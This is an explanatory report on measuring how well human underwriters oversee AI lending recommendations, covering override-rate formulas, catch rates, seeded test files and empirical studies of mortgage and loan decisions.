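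$$\text{high-side rate} = \frac{\text{recommended approvals that staff refused}}{\text{all recommended approvals}} = \frac{140}{7{,}000} = 2\%$$

$$\text{overall rate} = \frac{\text{all overrides}}{\text{all recommendations}} = \frac{350}{10{,}000} = 3.5\%$$

The overall rate is an average of the low-side and high-side rates, weighted by how often the system recommends each result. If a recession raised recommended refusals from 3,000 to 5,000, the overall rate would therefore rise to 4.5% even if staff behaved as before. An assessor should ask for the two rates separately, and check what the lender divided by. A lender that divides its 210 low-side overrides by its 7,070 approvals, rather than by the 3,000 recommended refusals, will report a low-side rate of 3% instead of 7%.

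### How bank examiners have used the rates

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, addressed the choice of denominator in a 1997 bulletin, *Credit Scoring Models*. The bulletin noted that vendors of credit scores calculated override rates in different ways, and it recommended the low-side and high-side formulas above. It covered scores for many kinds of loan, including mortgages. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and also supervises banks, gives the same formulas in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), whose chapters on underwriting and scoring date from March 2007.

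Both supervisors sort overrides by reason. An informational override is based on information the score didn't include, such as large deposits at the bank. A policy override applies a special rule management has set for certain applications. An intuitional override is based on judgement alone, or "gut feeling" in the OCC's words.

The reasons for overrides matter a good deal when measuring human control. Suppose 90 of the invented lender's 140 high-side overrides came from a management rule against lending on flats above restaurants. Those 90 would show that managers can constrain the system, but the underwriters who applied the rule exercised hardly any judgement. Informational overrides are better evidence that a person added something. But underwriters choose the code themselves and could easily record a hunch as "additional information", so an assessor should check that the file contains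 the information.

Examiners mostly worried about too many overrides. In the manual's chapter on scoring, the FDIC (2024) equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off score (the score below which a bank refuses credit). The OCC wanted each bank to set maximum override rates, track how the overridden loans performed, and phase out overrides that hadn't proved effective. Both agencies accepted a temporary rise in overrides while staff gained confidence in a new system.

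Neither supervisor prescribed a number, although lenders seem to have believed there was one. BankersOnline's *Question & Answer*, an undated trade column, confirms a rumour that some examiners looked for discrimination once overrides passed 10%, but adds that the figure wasn't in the examination procedures. The FDIC also lists a very low number of exceptions to lending policy as a warning sign, because the policy may be too vague for anyone to breach. Automation bias could also explain a low number, but the manual doesn't discuss it.

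The OCC bulletin also described how some banks undercounted overrides. They replaced the single cut-off score with a band, for example 190 to 210, sent every applicant inside it to an analyst, and left those applicants out of the override figures. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides from the top of the band.

Counting referrals with recommended refusals, as the OCC's method does, can greatly increase the low-side override rate. Suppose a lender's system recommends refusing 2,400 applicants, of whom staff approve 100, and refers another 1,000, of whom staff approve 600. The low-side rate is 4.2% without the referrals and 20.6% (700 out of 3,400) by the OCC's method. A decision on a referred file is not strictly an override, since the system recommended neither approval nor refusal. The clearest report would give the referrals and their outcomes on a separate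 line.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin along with the 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the April 2026 replacement, fixed rules count as models only if they rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. The old formulas still work, but the OCC no longer backs them.

### Why two teams with the same rate can have opposite effects

An override rate measures how often people disagree with the AI, but not who was right. To find that out, an assessor needs to know which recommendations were AI errors. An AI error here is a recommendation that a panel of experienced underwriters would reverse, given the full file and the lender's policy. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 recommendations are AI errors and two teams review the same files.

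| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors overridden | 120 | 240 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 230 | 110 |
| Total overrides | 350 | 350 |
| Catch rate (share of AI errors overridden) | 40% | 80% |
| Wrongful override rate (share of correct recommendations overridden) | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Errors before review | 300 | 300 |
| Errors after review | 410 | 170 |

Team A and Team B both report an override rate of 3.5%. Team A leaves 180 AI errors in place and adds 230 of its own, and applicants would have been better served without its review. Team B removes 130 errors in total.

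A high rate of agreement is equally hard to interpret. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether officers are exercising their own judgement. That is a good reason to investigate, but the figure alone can't show whether they are, because good reviewers may also agree with most recommendations. At the invented lender, perfect reviewers would override 300 recommendations and agree with the other 97%.

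### How many overrides have to be right?

Let $E$ be the number of AI errors, $C$ the number that staff catch, and $W$ the number of correct recommendations they wrongly reverse. Then

$$\text{errors after review} = E - C + W.$$

Review reduces the number of errors only if $C$ is larger than $W$, which means that more than half of all overrides must be right. With 350 overrides, at least 176 must be right. Team A has 120 right overrides (34%), and Team B has 240 (69%).

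This test doesn't measure how many AI errors staff miss, so an assessor also needs the catch rate. A team that made 15 overrides, ten of them correct, would pass the test but leave 290 of the 300 errors in place.

The rarity of AI errors makes the test harder to pass than it looks. Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $w$ the wrongful override rate. Review helps if

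$$c\,e > w\,(1-e), \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < c\,\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

When the AI's error rate is 3% ($e = 3\%$), a team that catches 40% of its errors must wrongly reverse fewer than 1.2% of correct recommendations to reduce the total number of errors. Team A reverses 2.4%. Mistaken reversals look rare to the underwriters who make them, but they add up over 9,700 correct recommendations.

By the same formula, a team whose overrides used to reduce total errors can start increasing them when the software improves, even if the team works exactly as before. Suppose an update cuts AI errors from 300 to 100 and Team B keeps its catch rate of 80% and its wrongful override rate of 1.1%. It now catches 80 errors and adds about 112, so the total rises from 100 to about 132. This supports the old supervisors' caution about overrides and means a lender has to repeat the measurement after every substantial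 update.

So far, every mistake has counted equally. In practice, approving someone who can't repay and refusing someone who can are different kinds of harm. Let $K_A$ be the average cost of a wrongful approval and $K_R$ the average cost of a wrongful refusal. A correct low-side override avoids a wrongful refusal, while a mistaken one creates a wrongful approval. If $q$ is the share of overrides that are right, low-side overrides are worthwhile when $qK_R > (1-q)K_A$, which gives

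$$q_{\text{low}} > \frac{K_A}{K_A+K_R}, \qquad q_{\text{high}} > \frac{K_R}{K_A+K_R}.$$

The two thresholds always add up to 100%, so a lender that requires more certainty to approve a loan against the system's advice should require less to refuse one.

Suppose a wrongful approval costs the lender $30,000 on average and a wrongful refusal costs it $6,000 in lost profit. To save the lender money, low-side overrides must be right more than 83% of the time, but high-side overrides only more than 17%. If 160 of Team B's 210 low-side overrides were right (76%), those 160 would save $960,000 and the other 50 would cost $1.5 million. A manager who looked only at the lender's accounts would stop low-side overrides, and 160 people would be refused mortgages they should have had.

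The lender's accounts leave out what a wrongful refusal costs the applicant, such as losing the house or paying more for a loan elsewhere. If this cost averaged $24,000, $K_R$ would rise to $30,000 and both thresholds would return to 50%. The same 210 overrides would then produce a net benefit of $3.3 million. An assessor can't say whether overrides are worthwhile without stating whose losses the calculation includes.

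### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender can check whether an override was right by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. As with the risk ratings under Article 172, this works only for loans the lender made. The invented lender can't use it to check its 140 high-side overrides, or to find missed errors among the 2,790 refusals on which staff and software agreed.

Even where outcomes can be observed, the OCC estimated that the quality of new loans may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. Comparison with the average borrower can also mislead. If eight of the 210 low-side borrowers default, their default rate is 3.8%, which may be several times that of the lender's other customers. But if the lender's policy is to accept a risk of up to 5%, those overrides performed as intended. Individual outcomes are even weaker evidence, because luck, such as losing or keeping a job, can lead a sound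 borrower to default or a reckless one to repay.

Model builders have the same problem and usually rely on assumptions. They use what the FDIC describes as "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have performed had the bank accepted them. These estimates are a weak basis for judging overrides, because an underwriter may have refused someone over a document that wasn't in the model's data, and accepted applicants with the same score could be quite different from that person.

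The direct solution is to lend to everyone and see who repays. The FDIC considers this too expensive and potentially harmful if the only purpose is to improve a model. But BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* reports that some high-volume lenders have tried it for brief periods, giving low credit limits to people they would normally refuse. That is feasible with a credit card, but a mortgage lender can't test the self-employed designer with a $500 loan when the house costs $300,000.

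### Three ways to find the errors

In an expert re-review, a panel of experienced underwriters decides a sample of closed files again without seeing the AI recommendation or the original decision. The sample has to include recommendations that staff accepted as well as ones they overrode, because the errors staff missed are among those they accepted.

For Team B, the panel could re-examine all 350 overrides and a random 500 of the 9,650 accepted recommendations. Suppose it finds that 240 overrides were right and that three of the 500 accepted recommendations were wrong. Three in 500 is 0.6%, which suggests about 58 missed errors among the 9,650. The estimated catch rate is

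$$\frac{240}{240+58} \approx 81\%.$$

The estimate is imprecise because only three errors were found. The 95% interval for the missed errors runs from about 20 to 169, which puts the catch rate between 59% and 92%. The lender could narrow these ranges by sampling more heavily from groups where errors are likely, such as self-employed applicants or cases in which the system reported low confidence, and weighting the results to match the full month.

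The panel may also be wrong. Two panels should decide some of the files independently, so that the lender knows how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of ordinary files, that is more than the 3% error rate they are supposed to measure. And because the panel applies the lender's own policy, it won't detect unfairness in the policy itself.

With **seeded test files**, the lender places applications with a known right answer among the real ones. The EDPS describes a similar method in X-ray baggage screening, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they found or missed each one.

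To test a mortgage lender's staff, an assessor could copy a closed file, change the identifying details and plant an error, such as the designer's misread profit ($86,000 instead of $68,000), with a recommendation to approve. Some test files should contain correct recommendations, because otherwise staff could score 100% by overriding everything. The lender also has to keep the fictional applications from reaching a credit bureau or triggering a decision letter.

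With seeded files, the lender knows the right answer immediately, for refusals as well as approvals, but can measure only the errors that somebody thought to plant. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when failures are rare, so planting more errors may also make staff perform better than they normally would. Adding 100 seeded errors to the invented lender's month raises the share of bad recommendations from 3% to about 4%. Instant feedback is useful for training, but it would also show underwriters what the test files look like, so for measurement it is better to wait until the end of the month.

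**Random assignment.** The log already records what the software alone would have decided. To find out how the recommendation affects underwriters, the lender also needs decisions from underwriters who haven't seen it. It could randomly choose half its files and have underwriters record a decision on those before the recommendation appears. Random selection should make the two halves similar, so a clear difference in errors is probably due to the recommendation. A panel still has to judge which decisions were errors.

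In *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Slosser, Aasa and Olsen proposed a related arrangement for public administration, with parallel human and automated tracks that are partly blind to each other. They point out that people can be wrong to override a machine or to trust it, so having a person involved doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Random assignment can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender assigns files to underwriters at random, and one approves 12% of recommended refusals while another approves 4%. Their applicants are alike on average, so out of every 100 recommended refusals, the first underwriter approves eight more that the second would probably have refused. Her borrowers' repayments give some indication of how those eight perform. This works only if the more lenient underwriter would also approve everyone the stricter one approves. With only a few dozen overrides each,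 the result will be very rough.

### How much 100 test files can show

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors. The measured catch rate is 40%, but another 100 files of the same kind would probably give a different number. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With $\hat p$ as the measured share, $n$ as the number of files and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

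$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 40 errors caught out of 100, the interval is about 31% to 50%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95% of repeated tests. The lender can be fairly confident that its staff miss at least half of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch a third or nearly half.

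Testing four times as many files would halve the width of the interval. If staff caught 160 of 400 errors, it would be 35% to 45%. For an individual underwriter who catches four of ten seeded errors, the interval is 17% to 69%, which is far too wide for a performance review. Suppose the team catches 40 of 100 errors, takes a training course, and then catches 50 of a new 100. The apparent improvement is ten percentage points, but the 95% interval is about −4 to +24, so the course may have had no effect.

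The calculation also assumes that the files are a fair sample of the errors that matter. If all 100 contain a misread tax return, the result measures how well staff catch misread tax returns, and no formula can turn it into an estimate of how well they catch bad house valuations.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

The EDPS calls for standard metrics of how well oversight works but doesn't propose any formulas. Researchers who study people working with AI have published several for "appropriate reliance", which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

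Two measures require each person to make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, **relative AI reliance** is the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, **relative self-reliance** is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

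Suppose underwriters work through 200 test files in this way. In 30 of them, the underwriter is wrong at first and the AI is right. The underwriter accepts the correction in 24 of these, so relative AI reliance is 80%. In another 20, the underwriter is right at first and the AI is wrong. The underwriter holds firm in nine of these, so relative self-reliance is 45%. These underwriters accept most of the AI's useful corrections, but they also give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one more than half the time, which is the pattern of automation bias. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

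The pair leaves out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first, and these cases matter in mortgage lending. If an underwriter forms her first view from the AI's summary of a tax return, one misread figure can make both wrong. The test should therefore give underwriters the original documents, and the assessor should report shared errors separately.

Another measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. It separates the ability to recognise errors from the general willingness to override:

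$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{wrongful override rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Staff who override correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rate score zero, however many overrides they make. Team A scores about 1.7 and Team B about 3.1. Team A can tell good recommendations from bad ones to some extent, but it still increases the number of errors because bad recommendations are so rare. An assessor can use $d'$ to compare two teams' skill, but needs the break-even formula to decide whether either team reduces errors.

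### Do staff have a real power to override?

A low catch rate may come from poor judgement, or from working conditions that stop people using good judgement. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier academic work. Reviewers must have the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override when appropriate, and intentions that fit the role, meaning that they are trying to prevent harm. The EDPS adds organisational needs, including enough time. An assessor can test most of these conditions and needs.

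Staff may have formal **authority** to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, the Polish public employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally change the category. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An assessor at a lender should interview underwriters without their managers and compare override rates between branches with similar applicants. If one of those branches has no overrides, the assessor should find out why.

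**Time** matters because staff need it both to find an error and to record the override. The invented lender's underwriters have 8.4 minutes per file. If accepting a recommendation takes one click but overriding it takes a 12-minute form and a manager's signature, each override takes longer than the time allowed for a whole file. The assessor can time how long accepting and overriding each take.

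**Information** means the documents behind the recommendation, such as the tax return. Explanations of the model's reasoning help less than one might hope. The EDPS cites research in which clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations.

**Freedom from penalty** is harder to establish because the pressure is often unspoken. According to the EDPS, staff may hesitate to override the system because they fear what will happen if it turns out to have been right. A lender can create this fear by accident if it questions the underwriter whenever a low-side override defaults, but blames the model when an AI-approved loan defaults. Underwriters will soon learn that it is safe to agree with the model. The assessor could take 20 defaults of each kind and count how many led to staff being questioned.

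Performance targets can also discourage staff from reviewing a system's output properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, their targets rewarded the number issued over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. A mortgage lender that pays underwriters by the number of files completed gives them a similar reason to accept the AI's recommendations.

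### Comparing overrides between groups of applicants

Staff discretion can correct a system's unfairness or add to it, so the OCC told examiners to look closely at overrides. Examiners could compare applicants whom a bank had approved despite low scores with refused applicants from a legally protected group who had similar scores. They could also compare applicants from a protected group whom staff had refused despite good scores with similar applicants whom staff had approved.

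The comparison of scores is essential. Suppose the invented lender's 210 low-side overrides divide between two groups as follows:

| Applicants the system recommended refusing | Group 1: staff approved | Group 2: staff approved |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 144 of 1,200 (12%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| Far below the cut-off | 16 of 800 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

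Staff treated the groups identically at each level of score, but more of Group 1 was close to the cut-off, where overrides are common. Group 1's overall override rate was therefore three percentage points higher, a gap that is too large to put down to chance and could be mistaken for staff favouring Group 1.

Equal override rates don't prove fairness, however, because the scores themselves may be biased. For example, the system might wrongly recommend refusing 15 of every 100 applicants just below the cut-off in Group 1, and 30 of every 100 in Group 2. If staff override 12 of every 100 in each group, they can catch at most 80% of the errors in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2. An assessor should therefore compare catch rates (the share of wrong recommendations that staff override) as well as override rates. One way is to prepare pairs of seeded files that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's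 group, and randomly assign the two versions to different underwriters.

Unequal treatment can also happen before the system makes a recommendation. The OCC warned about staff who help one applicant but not another improve an application, or who describe credit information subjectively before entering it. Both practices change the recommendation and do not appear in the override figures.

### What happens when the rate becomes a target

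If a manager sets a minimum override rate to prove human control, errors can increase. Suppose the invented lender requires a rate of at least 5%. Team B would need another 150 overrides, although only 60 AI errors remain uncaught. If 20 of the extra overrides were right and 130 were wrong, the team would meet its target, but its errors would rise from 170 to 280.

A maximum override rate does harm in a different way, by preventing some correct overrides. With a limit of 2%, Team B has to drop 150 of its 350 overrides. If it drops correct and incorrect overrides in proportion, it will fix about 137 errors and introduce 63, leaving 226 errors instead of 170.

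Staff can also meet an override target without changing any decisions. They can widen the referral band so that fewer decisions count as overrides, or record overrides under a different code. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether banks drop or change the codes for policy exceptions in ways that make tracking unreliable. More subtly, staff can edit the inputs and rerun the system until its result matches the underwriter's decision.

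Running the system again can be a legitimate correction rather than gaming. An underwriter who finds the misread profit, enters $68,000 and gets a new recommendation to refuse has exercised the control the lender wants. But if the log keeps only the last result, she will appear to have agreed with the AI. The lender should keep every recommendation, record what changed between runs, and count overrides against the first recommendation.

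Catch rates from seeded files are harder to manipulate, but a manager who picks the files can choose easy ones, and underwriters who recognise seeded files can check those more carefully than the rest. Someone outside the underwriting department should write the files, vary their difficulty and keep the answers secret until the month is over.

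## Do people who can override the AI make better lending decisions?

Few studies directly compare what an AI would have decided alone with what people decide after seeing its advice, and most of them concern loans other than mortgages. Their results conflict, partly because only some of the studies had reviewers with information that the software lacked.

### An AI that favoured men

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) examines whether human oversight prevents discrimination by an AI. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 banking and recruitment professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants.

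The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already played a game about trust. Each received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which tripled to 300 tokens. The borrower could return any amount, including nothing. The 705 bankers then chose whom to lend to, and were paid according to what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The recruiters chose people for a task of adding up numbers, and were paid in the same way.

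Every professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals who had an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

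Participants followed both AIs to the same extent. Without an AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias over nationality.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether people trusted the AI too much or too little. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice when it is right, rather than automation bias. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The Commission's own publicity, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), instead stressed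 that people were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness.

Participants followed the AI's advice only a little, but they followed discriminatory advice no less than fair advice. Even a weak influence can change the average result for women if it goes in the same direction in every pair.

The experiment shows that human oversight didn't remove the AI's discrimination, but it doesn't show that oversight made it worse. Using the generic AI led people to choose fewer women than they would have chosen alone. The AI strongly favoured men and people followed it only weakly, so the AI alone would probably have chosen even fewer.

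None of this research involved mortgages. Bankers earned an average of €4.40, had no documents to investigate, and chose between two people rather than approving or refusing one. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants may be more relevant to real lenders. Participants sided with the company when its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

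### Loan specialists who did worse than the AI

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience, some recruited through mortgage underwriters' groups. The specialists judged simplified versions of personal loan and mortgage applications to Home Credit, an international lender that had recorded whether the borrowers repaid on time.

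After ten practice files, each specialist decided 50 more, ten under each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI, in another they saw the AI's estimated probability of repayment, and in the other three they saw only whether this estimate was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned ten cents for each correct decision.

| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nobody (approve every applicant) | 66% |
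| Specialists without AI | 68% |
| Specialists who saw the AI's probability | 70% |
| Specialists who saw "above 50" or "below 50" | 74% |
| AI alone | 82% |

The AI alone would have made 18 errors in every 100 files. Specialists given the best form of advice made 26, so their overrides introduced eight more errors than they corrected. For specialists given the full probability, the difference was 12.

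Dreyfuss and Hoong found that specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, which helps explain why they did better with less information. A specialist who disliked an applicant could easily discount an estimate of 58%, but found "above 50" harder to dismiss. The choice of cut-off also mattered, as specialists made the correct decision only about 69% of the time with a cut-off of 30% and 67% with a cut-off of 70%. Desktop Underwriter already gives lenders a category rather than a probability, so mortgage underwriters may have some of this benefit.

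How far the result applies to mortgages depends on whether the underwriter has information the AI lacks. In this experiment, the AI had all the information the specialists had, so the specialists could improve on it only by reasoning better from the same facts. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this setup is increasingly realistic, because models can draw on more data than any underwriter sees. That is plausible for a salaried applicant with a clean record, but if software has misread the self-employed designer's tax return, an underwriter who opens the original has a fact the model lacks. The specialists had no tax return to open, and in the 50% condition they spent about 43 seconds on each application, compared with the 8.4 minutes available at the invented lender.

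### Overriding for a specific reason

A field experiment at a lender had a more encouraging result. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes the experiment in his paper "The Power of Disagreement", which varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation.

Seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate, though not much more frequent. Evaluators were more likely to override when the algorithm's factors seemed to contradict one another, and these overrides were more likely to improve the decision. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. According to Lu, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

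A worked example shows why the reason for an override matters so much. Suppose 300 of the invented lender's 10,000 recommendations are AI errors, and 180 of those files contain a specific contradiction, such as a tax return that shows less profit than the AI's summary. A similar contradiction appears in 97 of the 9,700 files with correct recommendations, where it has an innocent explanation. Underwriters who override whenever they find a contradiction will be right in

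$$\frac{180}{180+97} \approx 65\%$$

of cases. Suppose they instead override whenever a file makes them uneasy, and that they feel uneasy about the same 180 errors but also about 1,940 correct recommendations. They will now be right in

$$\frac{180}{180+1{,}940} \approx 8\%$$

of cases. Their catch rate is 60% either way, but the first approach cuts the total number of errors from 300 to 217, while the second raises it to 2,060.

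In the interview, Lu doesn't give a sample size or effect sizes, say what kind of loans the evaluators handled, or explain how he established that refused applicants would have repaid. The result is good evidence for showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons, but a mortgage lender can't tell from it how much improvement to expect. In the EDPS's account, by contrast, clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with simple explanations. Explanations probably help when they expose a contradiction and do harm when they make a bad recommendation sound convincing.

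### Loan officers who meet the borrower

At one small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back human decision-makers, who now see the AI's recommendation before deciding. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much extra the AI could charge risky borrowers, and competition had pushed the lender to look for a wider range of clients.

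*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a lender's profit on 18,490 loans with an estimate of what it would have earned on the terms an AI recommended. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The lender then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

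The officers' loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan they would have earned under the AI's terms. But the officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans, and their worst losses were larger than their best gains. As a share of the money lent, the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points.

Even this gain may not reflect better judgement. On average, officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, at a lower interest rate and for a longer term. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Because very few borrowers failed to repay, larger loans will usually look more profitable under that assumption.

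Profit also measures only the benefit to the lender. An officer who cuts a borrower's interest rate from 18% to 14% may reduce profit while helping the borrower, so some of the 43% may have been good decisions for the borrower. The data also include only approved loans, so they can't show how many applicants the officers wrongly refused.

The study is more useful for comparing when officers did better or worse. Officers added more profit when their notes contained "soft information", facts that are hard to enter in a form, such as a business's prospects, support from the borrower's family or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they shared a hometown with the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to mental fatigue.

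Soft information was associated with a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent. Personal ties, weak monitoring and pressure to approve were associated with losses of 0.6 to 1.0 points, and signs of fatigue or of distrust in the algorithm with losses of 0.2 to 1.5 points. These are correlations, and some of the signs are debatable. For instance, Chen and colleagues treat loans to people who already borrow elsewhere as a sign of algorithm aversion, but those loans may be harder to judge.

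In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information improved their decisions more, and personal ties and approval targets harmed them less. But fatigue and distrust of the algorithm harmed them more, perhaps because officers who worried about defaults were keener to rely on their own judgement.

Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, where a supplier lets a business customer pay later. Lenders with more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation reduced their credit risk more, especially with private companies that had no social media accounts. This is probably because the machine had less data on those companies, which left more for a person to add.

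### Better predictions, dearer loans

LendingClub, an American platform that matched individual borrowers with investors, had staff verify some borrowers chosen at random, even when its rules didn't require it. Random selection avoids a common problem in studies of human review, which is that if staff check only suspicious applications, those borrowers will default more often whatever the reviewers do.

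*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using data from 2007 to 2020. Borrowers whose applications a person had reviewed paid significantly higher interest rates. The increases also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's own rate.

A higher rate could itself cause default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from risks the algorithm had missed, and concluded that the increases mostly reflected the missed risks. They think reviewers interpreted the same information differently than the algorithm did. Verification may also have given reviewers new information, such as a document that contradicted the application.

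These reviewers seem to have improved the lender's estimates of risk, but they also tended to raise borrowers' interest rates. Woo and colleagues suggest that they did this partly as a precaution, because they doubted the AI or feared the consequences of a bad loan. *Second Opinions* is therefore evidence that people can add information to an AI's assessment, but not that their adjustments were the right size. It concerns interest rates on personal loans, so it doesn't show whether mortgage underwriters would approve the right people.

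### What American mortgage lenders do with the recommendation

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) provides the main evidence on mortgages. It covers nearly nine million American applications from 2018 and 2019 for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. Lenders had run every application through Desktop Underwriter or through a system belonging to Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans to people with small deposits or lower credit scores.

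The software recommended accepting 94% of applications and refusing 6%. Lenders refused about 7% of those it recommended accepting and approved about 40% of those it recommended refusing. Out of every 10,000 applications, lenders therefore refused about 660 and approved about 240 against the software's recommendation, so nearly three-quarters of the disagreements were refusals.

Many of these disagreements involved no personal judgement. A lender may refuse an applicant after a positive recommendation because it couldn't confirm her income, or because an appraiser valued the house at less than expected. Lenders also apply their own extra requirements, called overlays. Refusals based on these are policy overrides, like the invented lender's overrides for flats above restaurants.

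The software couldn't use race, but lenders' staff might have known it. Lenders disagreed with the software on 15% of applications from Black people and 8% of those from White people. They refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Most of this gap disappeared once Bhutta and colleagues accounted for the software's recommendation, credit score, debts, income, deposit size and other recorded factors. Among otherwise similar applicants, lenders were still about 2 percentage points more likely to refuse Black applicants than White ones. The gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic applicants. Compared with similar White applicants, lenders more often refused minority applicants whom the software accepted and less often approved those it rejected.

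Bhutta and colleagues argue that these figures overstate unequal treatment, because their data lack some legitimate factors, such as savings. Even the race-blind software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to accept Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The gaps were also largest at lenders that were strict with White applicants, and close to zero at the most lenient lenders. In the version published in 2025, the researchers still attribute at least part of the gap to factors missing from the data.

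This argument is fairly convincing for Black applicants. It is weaker for Asian and Hispanic applicants, because the software treated them almost the same as White applicants with similar records. Unequal help could also explain some refusals that look justified on paper. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or failed verification. In a separate survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays.

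Financial technology lenders are more automated, and their applicants deal mostly with a website. The unexplained gap between Black and White applicants was about 2 points larger at these lenders than elsewhere.

It is harder to say whether the overrides improved decisions. Among 48 lenders that made government-backed loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell at least 60 days behind within a year. This was still true when Bhutta and colleagues compared loans with similar recorded risks, which suggests that the extra requirements screened out some risk. But a lender can lower its default rate even if most of the borrowers it refuses would have repaid. Suppose 40 of 1,000 approved borrowers would default, or 4%. If the lender tightens its rules and refuses 100 of the 1,000, including ten who would have defaulted, its default rate falls to 3.3% (30 of 900), but it has turned away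 90 people who would have repaid.

### Car loans before and after the pandemic

If software usually makes better lending decisions than people, people who override it are less likely to improve the outcome. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* reports on a randomised experiment on car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, which covered two million applications in 40 American states. Chen and colleagues summarise it as finding that machine underwriters outperformed human ones. The human underwriters were worse at processing complex cases and had an incentive to underprice loans to win business.

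The experiment compared software with people, but didn't test people who reviewed the software's advice. It shows that a lender shouldn't assume an underwriter's own judgement is better than the software's, but it can't show whether a reviewer would have caught the software's mistakes.

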